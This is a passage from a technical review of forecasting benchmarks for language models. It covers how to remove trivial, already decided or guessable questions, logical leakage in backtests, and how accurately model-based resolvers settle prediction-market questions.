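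The dates and the choice of agencies change the original question little, because a meeting between these two presidents would be hard to hide and the forecast needs a deadline anyway. The definition changes it the most. People who ask whether Putin and Zelensky will meet usually want to know whether the two sides will negotiate seriously, and the answer to the repaired question can differ from the answer to that one. Adding more conditions would not fix this, so it is better to leave the question narrow and write a second one about whether both governments will announce a ceasefire by the same deadline.

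## Removing questions that are trivial, already decided or guessable from their wording

An unambiguous question can still be useless for testing a forecaster, because there may be a way to answer it correctly without forecasting anything. Four faults make this possible:

| Fault | Example | How to answer without forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is nearly certain | Will a January day in northern France be colder than a July day? | State the obvious |
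| The event has already been decided | Will the US government shut down for five days? (asked three weeks into a shutdown) | Look it up |
| Logical leakage: the answer follows from the question's selection | Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100? (asked in a 2025 backtest) | Work out why the question is in the test |
| The wording betrays the answer | Will a body turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit? | Notice that nobody would ask unless it had happened |

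Near-certain questions mostly waste effort, since all competent forecasters score about the same on them. Questions that are already decided or guessable from their wording do more harm, because they reward skills other than forecasting, such as searching or guessing how someone built the test.

### Nearly certain answers

The simplest screen is to have a model quickly forecast each question and drop those with extreme probabilities. Bosse and colleagues planned to drop questions forecast below 2% or above 98%, but found too few to be worth removing. Experts, however, rated 16.8% of a sample trivial or uninteresting, which would be about 250 questions if the same share held across FutureSearch's full set. Some of these may have been uninteresting even though their answers were uncertain. The screen also misses any question with a predictable answer if the model doesn't give it an extreme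 probability. If an experienced forecaster gives a treaty a 1% chance of ratification by December and the model gives it 30%, the screen keeps the question.

A filter for removing questions should depend only on the forecast, not on the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used market prices to select 1,568 Polymarket events for backtesting. It removed events for which the price already implied near certainty in the outcome that later occurred. This filter drops the market's confident forecasts only when they were right, so the wrong ones stay in the set.

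Suppose the market gives the favorite a 97% chance in each of 1,000 yes/no events and is perfectly calibrated. A strict version of this rule would remove the 970 events that the favorite won and keep the 30 upsets. The market's average Brier score would rise from 0.03 to 0.94, even though its forecasts were as good as possible. In the actual test, the market still beat all 12 models, scoring 0.498 against the best model's 0.546 (on a scale that covers several possible answers), and its real advantage may be larger. Dropping every event priced above 97%, regardless of outcome, would avoid the problem.

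### Events that have already been decided

Earlier examples of this fault include the shutdown question in FutureSearch's set and the news articles that report an event months late. A model can make the same mistake even when writing questions about the future, because its knowledge ends before the day it writes them. When Paleka and colleagues generated questions about 2028 for their consistency checks, they put the creation date, October 1, 2024, in the prompt. Otherwise the model might have treated events between its cutoff and that date as still in the future.

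*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents discover information, adds a safeguard at resolution. Its resolver may count only events that occurred between the question's start and end dates. If it can't establish when the event first occurred, it must mark the question as unresolvable. This catches already decided questions that the writer missed, but only after forecasters have worked on them. It also requires good evidence about dates, which late reports often lack.

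### Logical leakage

A forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer to a backtest question from the fact that the question has already been resolved. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe this as logical leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, using the example of a question from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in September 2022, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include the question, with the answer no. But she would not have turned 100 until April 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out yes, because nobody could have confirmed it by then.

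A question's deadline can also reveal that the answer is yes. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve to yes at any time but can't resolve to no until 2036. If it appears in a test of resolved questions in 2024, the answer is yes.

Paleka and colleagues cite the Sudan question as an example from the dataset by Halawi and colleagues. Halawi and colleagues chose questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some that might have stayed open. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset resolved early and so required no forecasting. In PROPHET, a dataset that Tao and colleagues published in 2025, the figure is at least 10%.

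Such rates are high enough to affect scores. Suppose a forecaster averages 0.20 on ordinary questions and uses this reasoning to answer 10% of the set correctly with certainty. Its average falls to 0.18, an improvement twice the gap between the forecasters in the first section who said 70% and 60%. A forecaster that doesn't know it is in a backtest cannot reason this way explicitly, but a model trained on such a set could still learn that questions with distant deadlines usually resolve yes.

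The remedy is to keep a question only if *every* possible answer could be known by the test date. For their consistency checks, Paleka and colleagues used only market questions that were originally due to resolve between May 1 and August 15, 2024, and did resolve in that period. This left just over 500 questions, of which 242 passed their other checks. The filter has to use the original deadline, because if a platform replaced it with the date the market closed, the Sudan question would look as if it had always been due in 2023.

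This rule excludes long-range questions, because a backtest has to fit between a model's cutoff and the present. It also doesn't help if selection happens before anyone writes a question. For example, a company that closes early in 2025 will get little news coverage later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which turned out to be zero. A writer working from late-2025 news is unlikely to ask that question, and will mostly write about companies that survived.

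Live questions can have the same fault when a resolver discards some of them. The *CruxBench* resolver must also mark a question as unresolvable if the event is not reported, and it may not infer an answer. Applied literally, this rule would discard many questions about events that did not happen, since newspapers seldom report non-events. A larger share of the remaining questions would then resolve to yes. A pipeline can reduce this bias by stating in advance that a question resolves to no if a suitable source has not reported the event by a certain date.

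### Why questions from news lean toward events that happened

Newspapers would report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. A model that turns articles into yes/no questions will therefore write mostly about things that happened, unless its instructions prevent this.

The questions also include details from their source articles that nobody could have known to ask about. Besides the Detroit question, which names the 20400 block of Omira Street, Paleka and colleagues cite a Daily Oracle question about whether an apple juice recall would expand to several brands and a total of 133,500 cases. A sensible forecaster would give such a precise combination a tiny probability, but the answer is yes. Someone who knows that the questions come from news articles would do much better by answering yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over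 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

A common remedy is to add a second question with the opposite answer. The simplest way is to reverse the wording, so that "Will the bill pass?" becomes "Will the bill fail?" This balances yes and no answers but leaves the suspicious details in place. Daily Oracle already has a yes question and a no question for each article, yet it still includes the Detroit question.

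It works better to change the subject of the question, as Paleka and colleagues did when they turned a question about Tesla into one about Ford. If an article reported that Colorado would hold a referendum on abortion, a variation could be about an abortion referendum in Nevada or a gambling referendum in Colorado. Some of these events happened and others did not, so a detailed question no longer implies that the answer is yes.

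But the altered questions can introduce new clues. One original question was whether India would report a successful winter season for wheat and rapeseed. Its variations included the same question about wheat and hazelnuts in Turkey and about wheat and pistachios in Iran. Neither nut is a winter crop, so a forecaster could learn that the answer is usually no when the combination is odd. Paleka and colleagues also had to discard 2,095 of the 4,762 questions (44%) when they tried to resolve them. If non-events were harder to confirm, as seems likely, this removed some of the balance that the variations had added.

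A writer who knows the outcome can also reveal it through the choice of threshold. If growth came in at 0.7%, the writer may ask whether it will reach 0.7%. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* avoids this by using a fixed rule to set thresholds from figures published before the forecast date. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The rule can also produce questions where one answer is much more likely than the other, since nobody adjusts the threshold to make the answer uncertain.

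### What a small classifier can guess

To measure how often answers can be guessed from a question's wording, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to answer forecasting questions without any news. The model's original training data could not have included the outcomes of the test questions. They trained it further on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. For multiple-choice questions, the model was given the question and four options and had to pick a letter. For yes/no questions, they first balanced the answers so that always answering no would be right only half the time.

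| Questions | Chance | Classifier | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| The same pipeline rebuilt with newer models, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Metaculus, balanced yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| Manifold, balanced yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |

(The last column is calculated from the others. The paper's main text describes the 80% as a result for yes/no questions, but the appendix on the test gives it for four-choice questions.)

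Rebuilding the pipeline with DeepSeek-V3 and better prompts removed nearly half of the classifier's advantage over chance, but the questions were still much easier to guess than those written by people on Metaculus or Manifold.

Invented wrong options are probably part of the reason some multiple-choice questions can be guessed from their wording. A Daily Oracle question about how much Apple's shares would rise by the end of June 2024 has 149.5% as one option, which is easy to rule out for such a large company. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that model-written options seem to make answers easier to guess from the options alone. In one test with ten options per question, the correct answer could be picked 51% of the time without seeing the question or the image it referred to. A writer may also put the correct answer under one letter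 more often than the others, which random shuffling would fix.

Some of the classifier's success may be legitimate, because training on earlier questions could have taught it who was in office or which teams were winning, which also helps with real forecasts. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) raises a similar objection to tests that show models only the options. Models sometimes succeed by inferring the missing question, which takes real ability. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore flags a shortcut only if models pick the correct option *and* fail to reconstruct the question. No equivalent test exists for a yes/no forecasting question, which consists only of its wording. A developer would have to read the questions the classifier gets right and judge whether it used a clue or a sensible base rate.

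A low score doesn't prove that the set is clean either, because a stronger classifier might find clues that DeBERTa missed. Large models can provide a second check. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no search or other context, and compares their scores with a forecast based only on the base rate. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, the best of eight models without search achieved a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. That is reassuring, but those models had not trained on similar questions, so they couldn't have learned patterns in the set. Large models also know more about the world than DeBERTa does, so it is harder to tell whether their scores come from knowledge or from clues in the questions.

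The classifier is more useful for diagnosis than as a filter. If it does well, the developer can find out which clues it uses, change the writer's instructions and generate the whole set again. Deleting every question it answers correctly would repeat the mistake of screening by outcome. Suppose 1,000 questions contain suspiciously precise details and 800 of them resolve to yes. A classifier that always says yes to such questions gets those 800 right. Deleting them leaves 200 such questions, all of which resolve to no, so precise details become a perfectly reliable clue that the answer is no. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, makes the related point that removing a clue from every question preserves the test, but removing the questions that contain it does not.

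### Free-text answers

Chandak and colleagues chose a free-text format for OpenForesight, so a forecaster can't guess by leaning toward yes or no or by ruling out invented options. Grading the answers with a model seems to work well. Two grading models agreed on about 97% of answers in the validation set, and the researchers agreed with their grades more than 95% of the time.

A free-text question may still have only a few plausible answers. One validation question asks which of three named golfers will have the lowest first-round score at the Scottish Open. Another asks which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm will affect, and the untrained Qwen3-8B correctly answered Victoria. A third asks who will keep a resolution from reaching the floor of the US House of Representatives, which is usually up to the Speaker.

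The format also reveals that the event happened. A forecaster asked which country will face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025, can infer that some country will. Someone forecasting in June would first have had to estimate how likely that was. A question writer could restore this uncertainty by accepting "none" as an answer and including enough questions for which it is correct, but those questions cannot be generated from an article about a tariff.

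Training a model only on free-text questions may not improve its forecasts in other formats. When Chandak and colleagues did this, the model did not improve on yes/no questions from Metaculus. They therefore added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions to the final training data, so some of the problems of yes/no questions remained.

### Live questions lean toward no

Questions written before the event tend to resolve to no. News articles often report that a government or company intends to do something, and the obvious question is whether it will do so within three months. Bosse and colleagues found that these questions almost always resolve to no, because large institutions take longer than that. Their examples include deadlines for European Union policies and the ratification of labor agreements at Canada Post. Of all 1,499 of their questions, 436 (29.1%) resolved to yes and 1,058 to no, and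 the resolver annulled the other five.

This is a less serious fault than the lean in questions from news, because knowing that institutions are slow is part of forecasting and helps with real decisions, while knowing that a question came from a newspaper does not. The share of questions that resolved yes is also close to the 30% on Metaculus. But if too many questions reward the same insight, the set measures little else, and always answering no would have been right for 71% of the questions that resolved.

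The models did not fully allow for this. Their average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, about 8 to 13 percentage points too high, even though they were instructed to put extra weight on the status quo. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models also overestimated the chance of a yes on another set of resolved yes/no questions, by 7 to 14 points on average.

The question writer may share the bias. It was told to aim for questions with a probability between 30% and 70%. If it had judged those probabilities well, at least 30% of the questions should have resolved to yes, and probably closer to half. A quick forecast by a similar model would not have caught the problem, because it would have considered many of the same plans likely to succeed.

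If a forecaster's average forecast is too high by b, subtracting b from every forecast improves its Brier score by b². For the bias here, the gain would be between 0.006 and 0.016. A forecaster could therefore improve noticeably by learning the question set's base rate, without learning anything about the events.

One remedy is to reverse the wording of half the live questions, chosen at random. "Will the two sides ratify the agreement by December 31?" would become "Will the agreement still be unratified at the end of December 31?" About half of the answers would then be yes, and a forecaster could no longer gain by shifting every forecast in one direction. It could still gain by predicting delay, so developers also need to vary the events and deadlines, for example by giving some plans a year to succeed instead of three months.

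### Do stronger models score better?

If a question set measures forecasting ability, stronger models should do better on it. Bosse and colleagues tested this with five models. One model gathered evidence from the web, and the forecasting model then gave a probability based on that evidence.

| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.123–0.146 |
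| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141–0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.146–0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155–0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.168–0.191 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model, came first, and the larger model beat the smaller one in both families. When Bosse and colleagues randomly resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of the resamples. All five models beat a constant forecast of 29%, which would have scored about 0.207. About two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 came from better refinement, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so the bias toward yes does not explain most of the lead.

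This is good evidence that the questions are not mostly trivial or random. It does not prove that they are free of shortcuts, because a stronger model is probably better at finding those too. A set that leaked one answer in ten could produce the same ranking. The ranking is also weak evidence that the questions can separate forecasters of similar ability, since these models differ greatly in size and age.

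Some comparisons are also uneven. The Gemini 2.5 models worked from different research than the other three, so the gap between GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro may partly reflect the evidence they received. Gemini 3 Pro came out during the period the questions cover, so its training could in principle have included some early outcomes. It was also the main resolver, and may have made the same mistakes in both roles.

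Bosse and colleagues then tested whether more effort improves forecasts. For 500 randomly chosen questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions whose answers would help with the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

The paper's abstract calls this improvement significant, but the forecasts with subquestions were better in only 94.4% of resamples, just short of the usual 95% even for a one-sided test. The subquestion research also took place two days after the original research, so newer information may explain some of the gain. And the forecaster had more material, which might have helped just as much without dividing the question into parts.

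With subquestions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved only because its forecasts were better calibrated. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, which means the model became slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Because the models' forecasts on this set were too high on average, subtracting a constant from each might have produced much of the same gain. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of research, done on the same day, with and without subquestions, and would correct both sets of forecasts for the bias toward yes.

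## Settling questions with language models

Every Brier score on FutureSearch's questions depends on whether the recorded answers are right. AI agents supplied those answers between January 15 and 22, 2026, about two weeks after the last deadline. Other developers have built similar resolvers for prediction markets and compared the resolvers' answers with the official outcomes. The reported accuracies vary widely, but much of the variation comes from differences in which questions the developers chose and how they calculated accuracy.

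### From the criteria to an answer

Take FutureSearch's question about Pakistan's IMF loan, which required the Executive Board both to complete a review and to approve a payment between October 15 and December 31, 2025. A resolver has to do up to five things:

1. Read the criteria. Only the Board's decision counts, not an earlier agreement with IMF staff.
2. Find evidence that the criteria admit. An IMF press release about the Board's vote would do, but a search engine's two-line summary of a newspaper article would not.
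3. Establish the date of the event, which may differ from the date of the report. A press release from January 2 can prove that the Board voted on December 30. An article from December 20 about a vote planned for the following week proves nothing.
4. Decide on yes, no or annulment. A yes needs one reliable report of the vote. A no needs a reason to think that a vote would have left a trace, such as the IMF's habit of announcing these decisions. If the source has disappeared or the criteria give no answer, the resolver annuls the question.
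5. Pass the question to another model or a person if the evidence conflicts or the criteria are unclear.

The resolution prompt that Bosse and colleagues published concentrates on the first two steps. The agent must interpret the criteria very literally and keep looking for the named source even after finding a snippet that suggests an answer. It must also write an argument that would convince someone who has just lost money on the question, including every link and the exact wording of every search. In a separate field, it must imagine that it made one subtle mistake and describe it. This shows a person checking the answer where to look first, though it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

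A resolver that runs the day after a question's deadline may miss an event that newspapers have not yet reported. Waiting two weeks, as FutureSearch did, gives late reports time to appear, but web pages may also change in the meantime.

### Three agents and a tiebreaker

FutureSearch's resolver uses three web-research agents to settle each question. All three run on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but one has a different prompt from the other two. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, breaks the tie.

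The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions (8.7%). The two with identical prompts disagreed on 70, so running the same agent twice changes almost 5% of the answers. The agent with the different prompt disagreed with the other two on 100 and 102 questions.

These three counts add up to 272. If every answer had been yes or no, they would add up to 262, because each two-to-one split contains two disagreeing pairs. So on about ten questions the agents seem to have produced three different results, one of which was presumably a vote to annul or no answer.

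Opus agreed with the Gemini majority in 74% of the cases that had one. It overrode the majority in the rest, about 31 questions, or 2% of the set. All five annulments also came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions.

To check the final answers, Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to settle 100 randomly chosen questions carefully, which took 13 minutes each on average. The resolver matched the expert on 96 of them. Of the other four, it resolved one as yes that should have been no, one as no that should have been yes, and two as yes or no that should have been annulled. With a sample this small, the true accuracy rate remains uncertain.

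The resolver was worse at annulling questions than at answering them. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the resolver annulled only one of those three. If 3% is typical, the resolver should have annulled about 45 of the 1,499 questions, so the set may contain some 40 questions with unjustified answers.

Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini 3 Pro, which tends to accept Google's search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allow the source. Their prompt may also contribute. It tells the agent to settle the question "to YES or NO", and the answer field accepts only true or false. An agent that thinks the question should be annulled can say so only in the field for weaknesses. Opus did annul some questions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation, but making annulment a regular option would have no drawback.

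The tiebreaker can't fix this problem either, because it receives only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagree. If all three agents settle a question that has no valid answer the same way, no other model checks it.

### How a resolver gets the answer wrong

A resolver often has to establish that something did not happen. For a prominent event, a lack of news reports is enough evidence. If the United States had attacked Greenland, for example, newspapers would have reported it. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence for another of FutureSearch's questions, on whether the European Union or Italy would formalize financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of Blue-Raman, an undersea cable. Such a tender could appear on an official website without any news coverage.

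FutureSearch's question about Venezuela-related sanctions went wrong because the Gemini agents found no search results suggesting that the US Treasury had added five people or organizations to its list, and treated this as evidence that it had not. They should have consulted the list itself, which is a searchable database.

These agents have trouble with databases because using one requires filling in a form or search bar. Bosse and colleagues found this problem in almost every tool they had tried, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. The same tools struggled with pages that load their content only after a click and with finding particular values in long PDF files. OpenAI's Operator was the exception. The agents usually still succeed because the figure they need also appears elsewhere, but they sometimes misread the secondary source.

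Pages that change after the deadline cause a different kind of error. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 grants from a road-safety program on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. In January, Gemini 3 Pro opened the current page and settled the question based on a "last updated" date within the period. That date is weak evidence because it may not show what the page contained earlier. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either concluded that nobody could verify the answer or found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A pipeline could avoid the problem by saving a copy of each named source at the deadline.

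A source can also mislead a resolver that reads it correctly. *When prediction markets fail*, from a16z crypto, an arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a market on when the 2025 government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the rules relied on a government website that did not announce the end until November 13. People who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets. Another market, on territorial control in Ukraine, depended on an online map that someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. A resolver that followed the rules literally would give the official answer in both cases. Only better criteria, such as requiring a second source, could have prevented these problems.

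a16z crypto proposes that a market should name the exact model version, prompt and sources when it opens, so that traders know in advance how it will be settled. Question sets could adopt this rule as well. It would stop developers from trying several resolvers and keeping the one whose answers suit them. It wouldn't make the answers right, and the pages that the model reads could still change.

### Voting and debate

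FutureSearch's agents worked separately, and disagreement only triggered another opinion. Models can instead read each other's arguments. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,189 Kalshi questions, all from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. (An oracle, in this field, is whatever decides a market's outcome.)

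A search engine retrieved up to ten sources for each question, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date. DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model received the same sources, and each answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. It is unclear which OpenAI model was used, because the description of the method gives GPT-5 Nano while the results tables list GPT-4o, an older and larger model.

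| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after a round of debate | 76.1% |

For comparison, always answering no would have scored 59%. Voting barely helped, as the weighted vote got only about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek-V3 alone. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the published tests compare the two kinds of vote and the debate only with each other, not with DeepSeek-V3 alone. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have scored about 91%, but the models tended to fail on the same questions.

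In the debate, each model first answered alone, then read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two correct answers can't explain a drop of seven percentage points. The paper's own counts therefore don't support Kota's conclusion that debate did serious harm because confident models with wrong answers persuaded the others.

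Even before they read each other's arguments, the debating models were less accurate than those in the voting experiment. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the voting experiment. Kota describes the first round as identical to the voting procedure, so some unreported difference must have lowered the scores. It may have been the prompt, since the debate used its own.

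The experiment is therefore poor evidence that debate makes resolvers worse, but it does suggest that debate is not worth the extra round. On the 187 questions where the models initially disagreed, the answer after the debate was right about 54% of the time. In the voting experiment, which needed no second round, the majority was right on 57.8% of the questions with a split vote.

### Errors caused by missing evidence

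Kota also read wrong answers to find out what had caused them. One market asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but the ten sources listed other hosts and never mentioned him, so all three models answered no. Another asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models' responses correctly stated that a forecast doesn't prove what the index actually did, but the models still answered no.

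A third case concerned whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The models worked out from the sources that the cuts came to about $825 billion, but answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

In all these cases, the right answer was yes, but the models treated missing evidence as a no. A few chosen examples can't establish how common this error is, but the setup encouraged it. The models had to choose yes or no, could not search again, and were told to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous. Kota recommends letting them abstain, and sending questions about prices to a data service instead of a search engine.

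### Passing doubtful cases to people

A resolver with a 17% error rate can still be useful if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Kota tested two signals, whether the three models agreed and how confident they were on average, with the dividing line at the median confidence of 0.91:

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
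| Split, higher confidence | 46 | 56.5% |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.2% |

The models' confidence is informative only when they agree. The first row covers 47% of the questions, and these could be settled automatically with few errors. The 97.9% may be slightly too high, because Kota set the dividing line using the same questions. A different set of questions or models would need its own dividing line.

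The cost of passing on the rest can be estimated from FutureSearch's 13 minutes per question. The next table assumes that people take that long and always get the answer right:

| Questions passed to people | Number | Hours of work | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 203 |
| Split votes | 211 | 46 | 114 |
| All except unanimous answers with higher confidence | 626 | 136 | 12 |

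Reviewing only the split votes is efficient, since about 42% of them are wrong, but it leaves more than half of the errors in place. Removing most of the remaining errors takes another 90 hours. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many people will use, but it would take too long for a training set of 50,000 questions. Developers of such a set might drop the doubtful questions instead, but this makes the set easier and less varied, because the doubtful questions are concentrated in certain subjects. The models disagreed on 24% of Kota's politics questions but only 13% of the sports questions.

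FutureSearch passes its split votes to a stronger model instead of a person. Having people settle all 131 would have taken about 28 hours, which seems reasonable for a question set that others will use to rank forecasters. This human review wouldn't have caught the annulments that all three agents missed.

### The resolvers built by Chainlink and UMA

Companies that supply outcomes to blockchain programs have tested their own resolvers. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a system that ran GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket markets, each with more than $100,000 in trades. The system rewrites the question with explicit dates, collects the full text of relevant web pages, and reasons from that text to an answer. Its answers matched the official outcome 89.3% of the time.

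Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 99.7% on sports to 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Many of the errors were on questions involving time, such as how often Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin in March, or whether one announcement came before another. Chainlink found that restating questions with clear dates consistently improved accuracy.

Kota gives the accuracy of UMA's resolver, the Optimistic Truth Bot, as about 90% in one place and about 78% in another. Both figures come from one June 2025 post, in which UMA (2025) claims "upwards of 90%" in the summary but reports 78% across all types of market and 95% for markets that resolved to a plain yes or no.

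The last two figures differ because the bot can also answer "50-50" or "too early", and the 95% leaves out cases of those kinds. If all the omitted cases counted as errors in the 78%, then the 95% covers about 82% of the markets (0.78/0.95). The bot's caution lowers its overall score, but waiting is often the right decision. According to UMA, more than 80% of disputes arise because someone proposed an answer too early. (Kota also quotes a cost of half a cent per market, but the UMA post cited for it gives no cost.)

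An earlier prototype, which relied on web scraping that often failed to find accurate information, was only about 60% accurate, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). The newer bot routes each question to one of two solvers. One searches the web. The other writes a short program that fetches a price or a score directly from a data service, and it is largely responsible for the bot's 99.3% accuracy on sports and asset prices. On markets about whether someone will say a particular word, where the bot needs a transcript, accuracy falls to 72% even without the "too early" cases.

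A third component, the overseer, checks each answer and can send it back with a hint about what went wrong. According to a July post by UMA (2025), the overseer rejects any answer if the market price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite. The bot starts work only after a person has proposed an outcome, which suggests that evidence is available. Traders therefore help it with both the answer and the timing. A newly written forecasting question has no traders, so the bot would probably do worse on it.

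### Disputed markets

Disputed markets should be harder to settle. Wen, Zhou and Huang found that models were bad at predicting disputes from the rules but much better at settling them. They tested settlement on 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and UMA had since resolved. Five models each searched the web, answered every question three times, and gave their majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with UMA's final ruling | Same answer all three times |
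|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three are separated by only four questions, so their order means little. The last row shows that consistency across repeated runs is not a reliable measure of accuracy. GPT-4o Search Preview was much more consistent than GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often.

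The 89.6% is less impressive than it looks because many disputed markets are not hard to settle. If most disputes concern timing, as UMA reports, the answer is often obvious by the final ruling. The models may also have seen the rulings. Wen, Zhou and Huang told them to use only information from before each ruling, but later articles could still appear in the search results. A model can also agree with UMA and still be wrong, especially in cases like the one over Zelensky's suit.

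### Why these accuracies can't be ranked

| Resolver | Questions | Evidence | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink | Heavily traded Polymarket markets | Full text of web pages | Polymarket's outcome | 89.3% |
| UMA | Mostly Polymarket markets, as they settle | Web search, data services and market prices | The market's outcome | 78% or 95% |
| Wen, Zhou and Huang, best model | Disputed Polymarket markets | Web search | UMA's ruling | 89.6% |
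| Kota, weighted vote | Kalshi markets | Up to ten sources from a single search | Kalshi's outcome | 83.4% |
| Bosse and colleagues | Model-written questions | Web search two weeks after the last deadline | One expert's answers | 96% |

The mix of subjects in a question set can by itself change which of two systems scores higher. Given its accuracy on each subject, Chainlink's system would score about 85% on a set with no sports questions and about 92% on one that was half sports. Kota's weighted vote scored 92.9% on sports questions and 58.0% on questions about companies.

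The two systems also had different evidence. Kota gave the models a fixed set of sources to compare their reasoning, so they couldn't look further when the sources were useless. FutureSearch's agents could keep searching and read articles published weeks after the event. Some of the gap between 83% and 96% must come from this difference, but nobody can tell how much without running both systems on the same questions.

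The least visible difference between the scores is what they count as the correct answer. Four of the five measure agreement with a platform's resolution, which may be wrong or may settle a question that had no clear answer. To resolve its market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, for example, Polymarket had to choose between official results that declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and widespread reports of fraud. A resolver that disagreed with the platform would be marked wrong whatever its reasons.

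FutureSearch's standard is stricter in one respect, because the expert could annul questions. Excluding the three annulled questions, the resolver was right on 95 of 97, or 98%. But the expert used AI tools, and so may have missed some errors that those tools and the resolver both made.

These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents are probably better at filling in forms and reading long files, which would prevent some of the failures that Bosse and colleagues describe. But they still can't recover a page that nobody archived, and better reading won't show that an obscure tender never took place.

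### Matching free-text answers

Free-text questions, like those in OpenForesight, also require deciding whether the forecast means the same thing as the recorded answer. An exact text comparison would reject "Pope Leo XIV" if the recorded answer was "Leo XIV", so developers give a model the question, the recorded answer and the forecast, and ask whether the two answers match. This is much easier than settling a question because the model doesn't have to search for evidence or work out dates. Chandak and colleagues seldom disagreed with their matching model's grades.

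The remaining difficulties mostly concern how exact an answer has to be. The table shows illustrative rulings for the question about the name that the new pope would take:

| Forecast | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Yes | The title adds nothing |
| Leo | Depends on the criteria | They should specify whether the number is required |
| Leo XIII | No | The number belongs to a different pope |
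| Robert Prevost | No | He is the right man, but the question asks for his new name |
| Leo XIV or Francis II | No | Otherwise forecasters could gain by listing several names |

Such rules are safest in the resolution criteria, where they tell forecasters how exact to be and hold different matching models to the same standard. Numerical answers need similar rules about units and rounding so that a program can compare them without a model.

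A matching model compares forecasts with the recorded answer without checking whether that answer is correct. If the recorded answer is wrong, the model will reject correct forecasts and accept wrong ones, however well it compares the words. A high rate of agreement on matching is therefore not evidence that the recorded answers are true.

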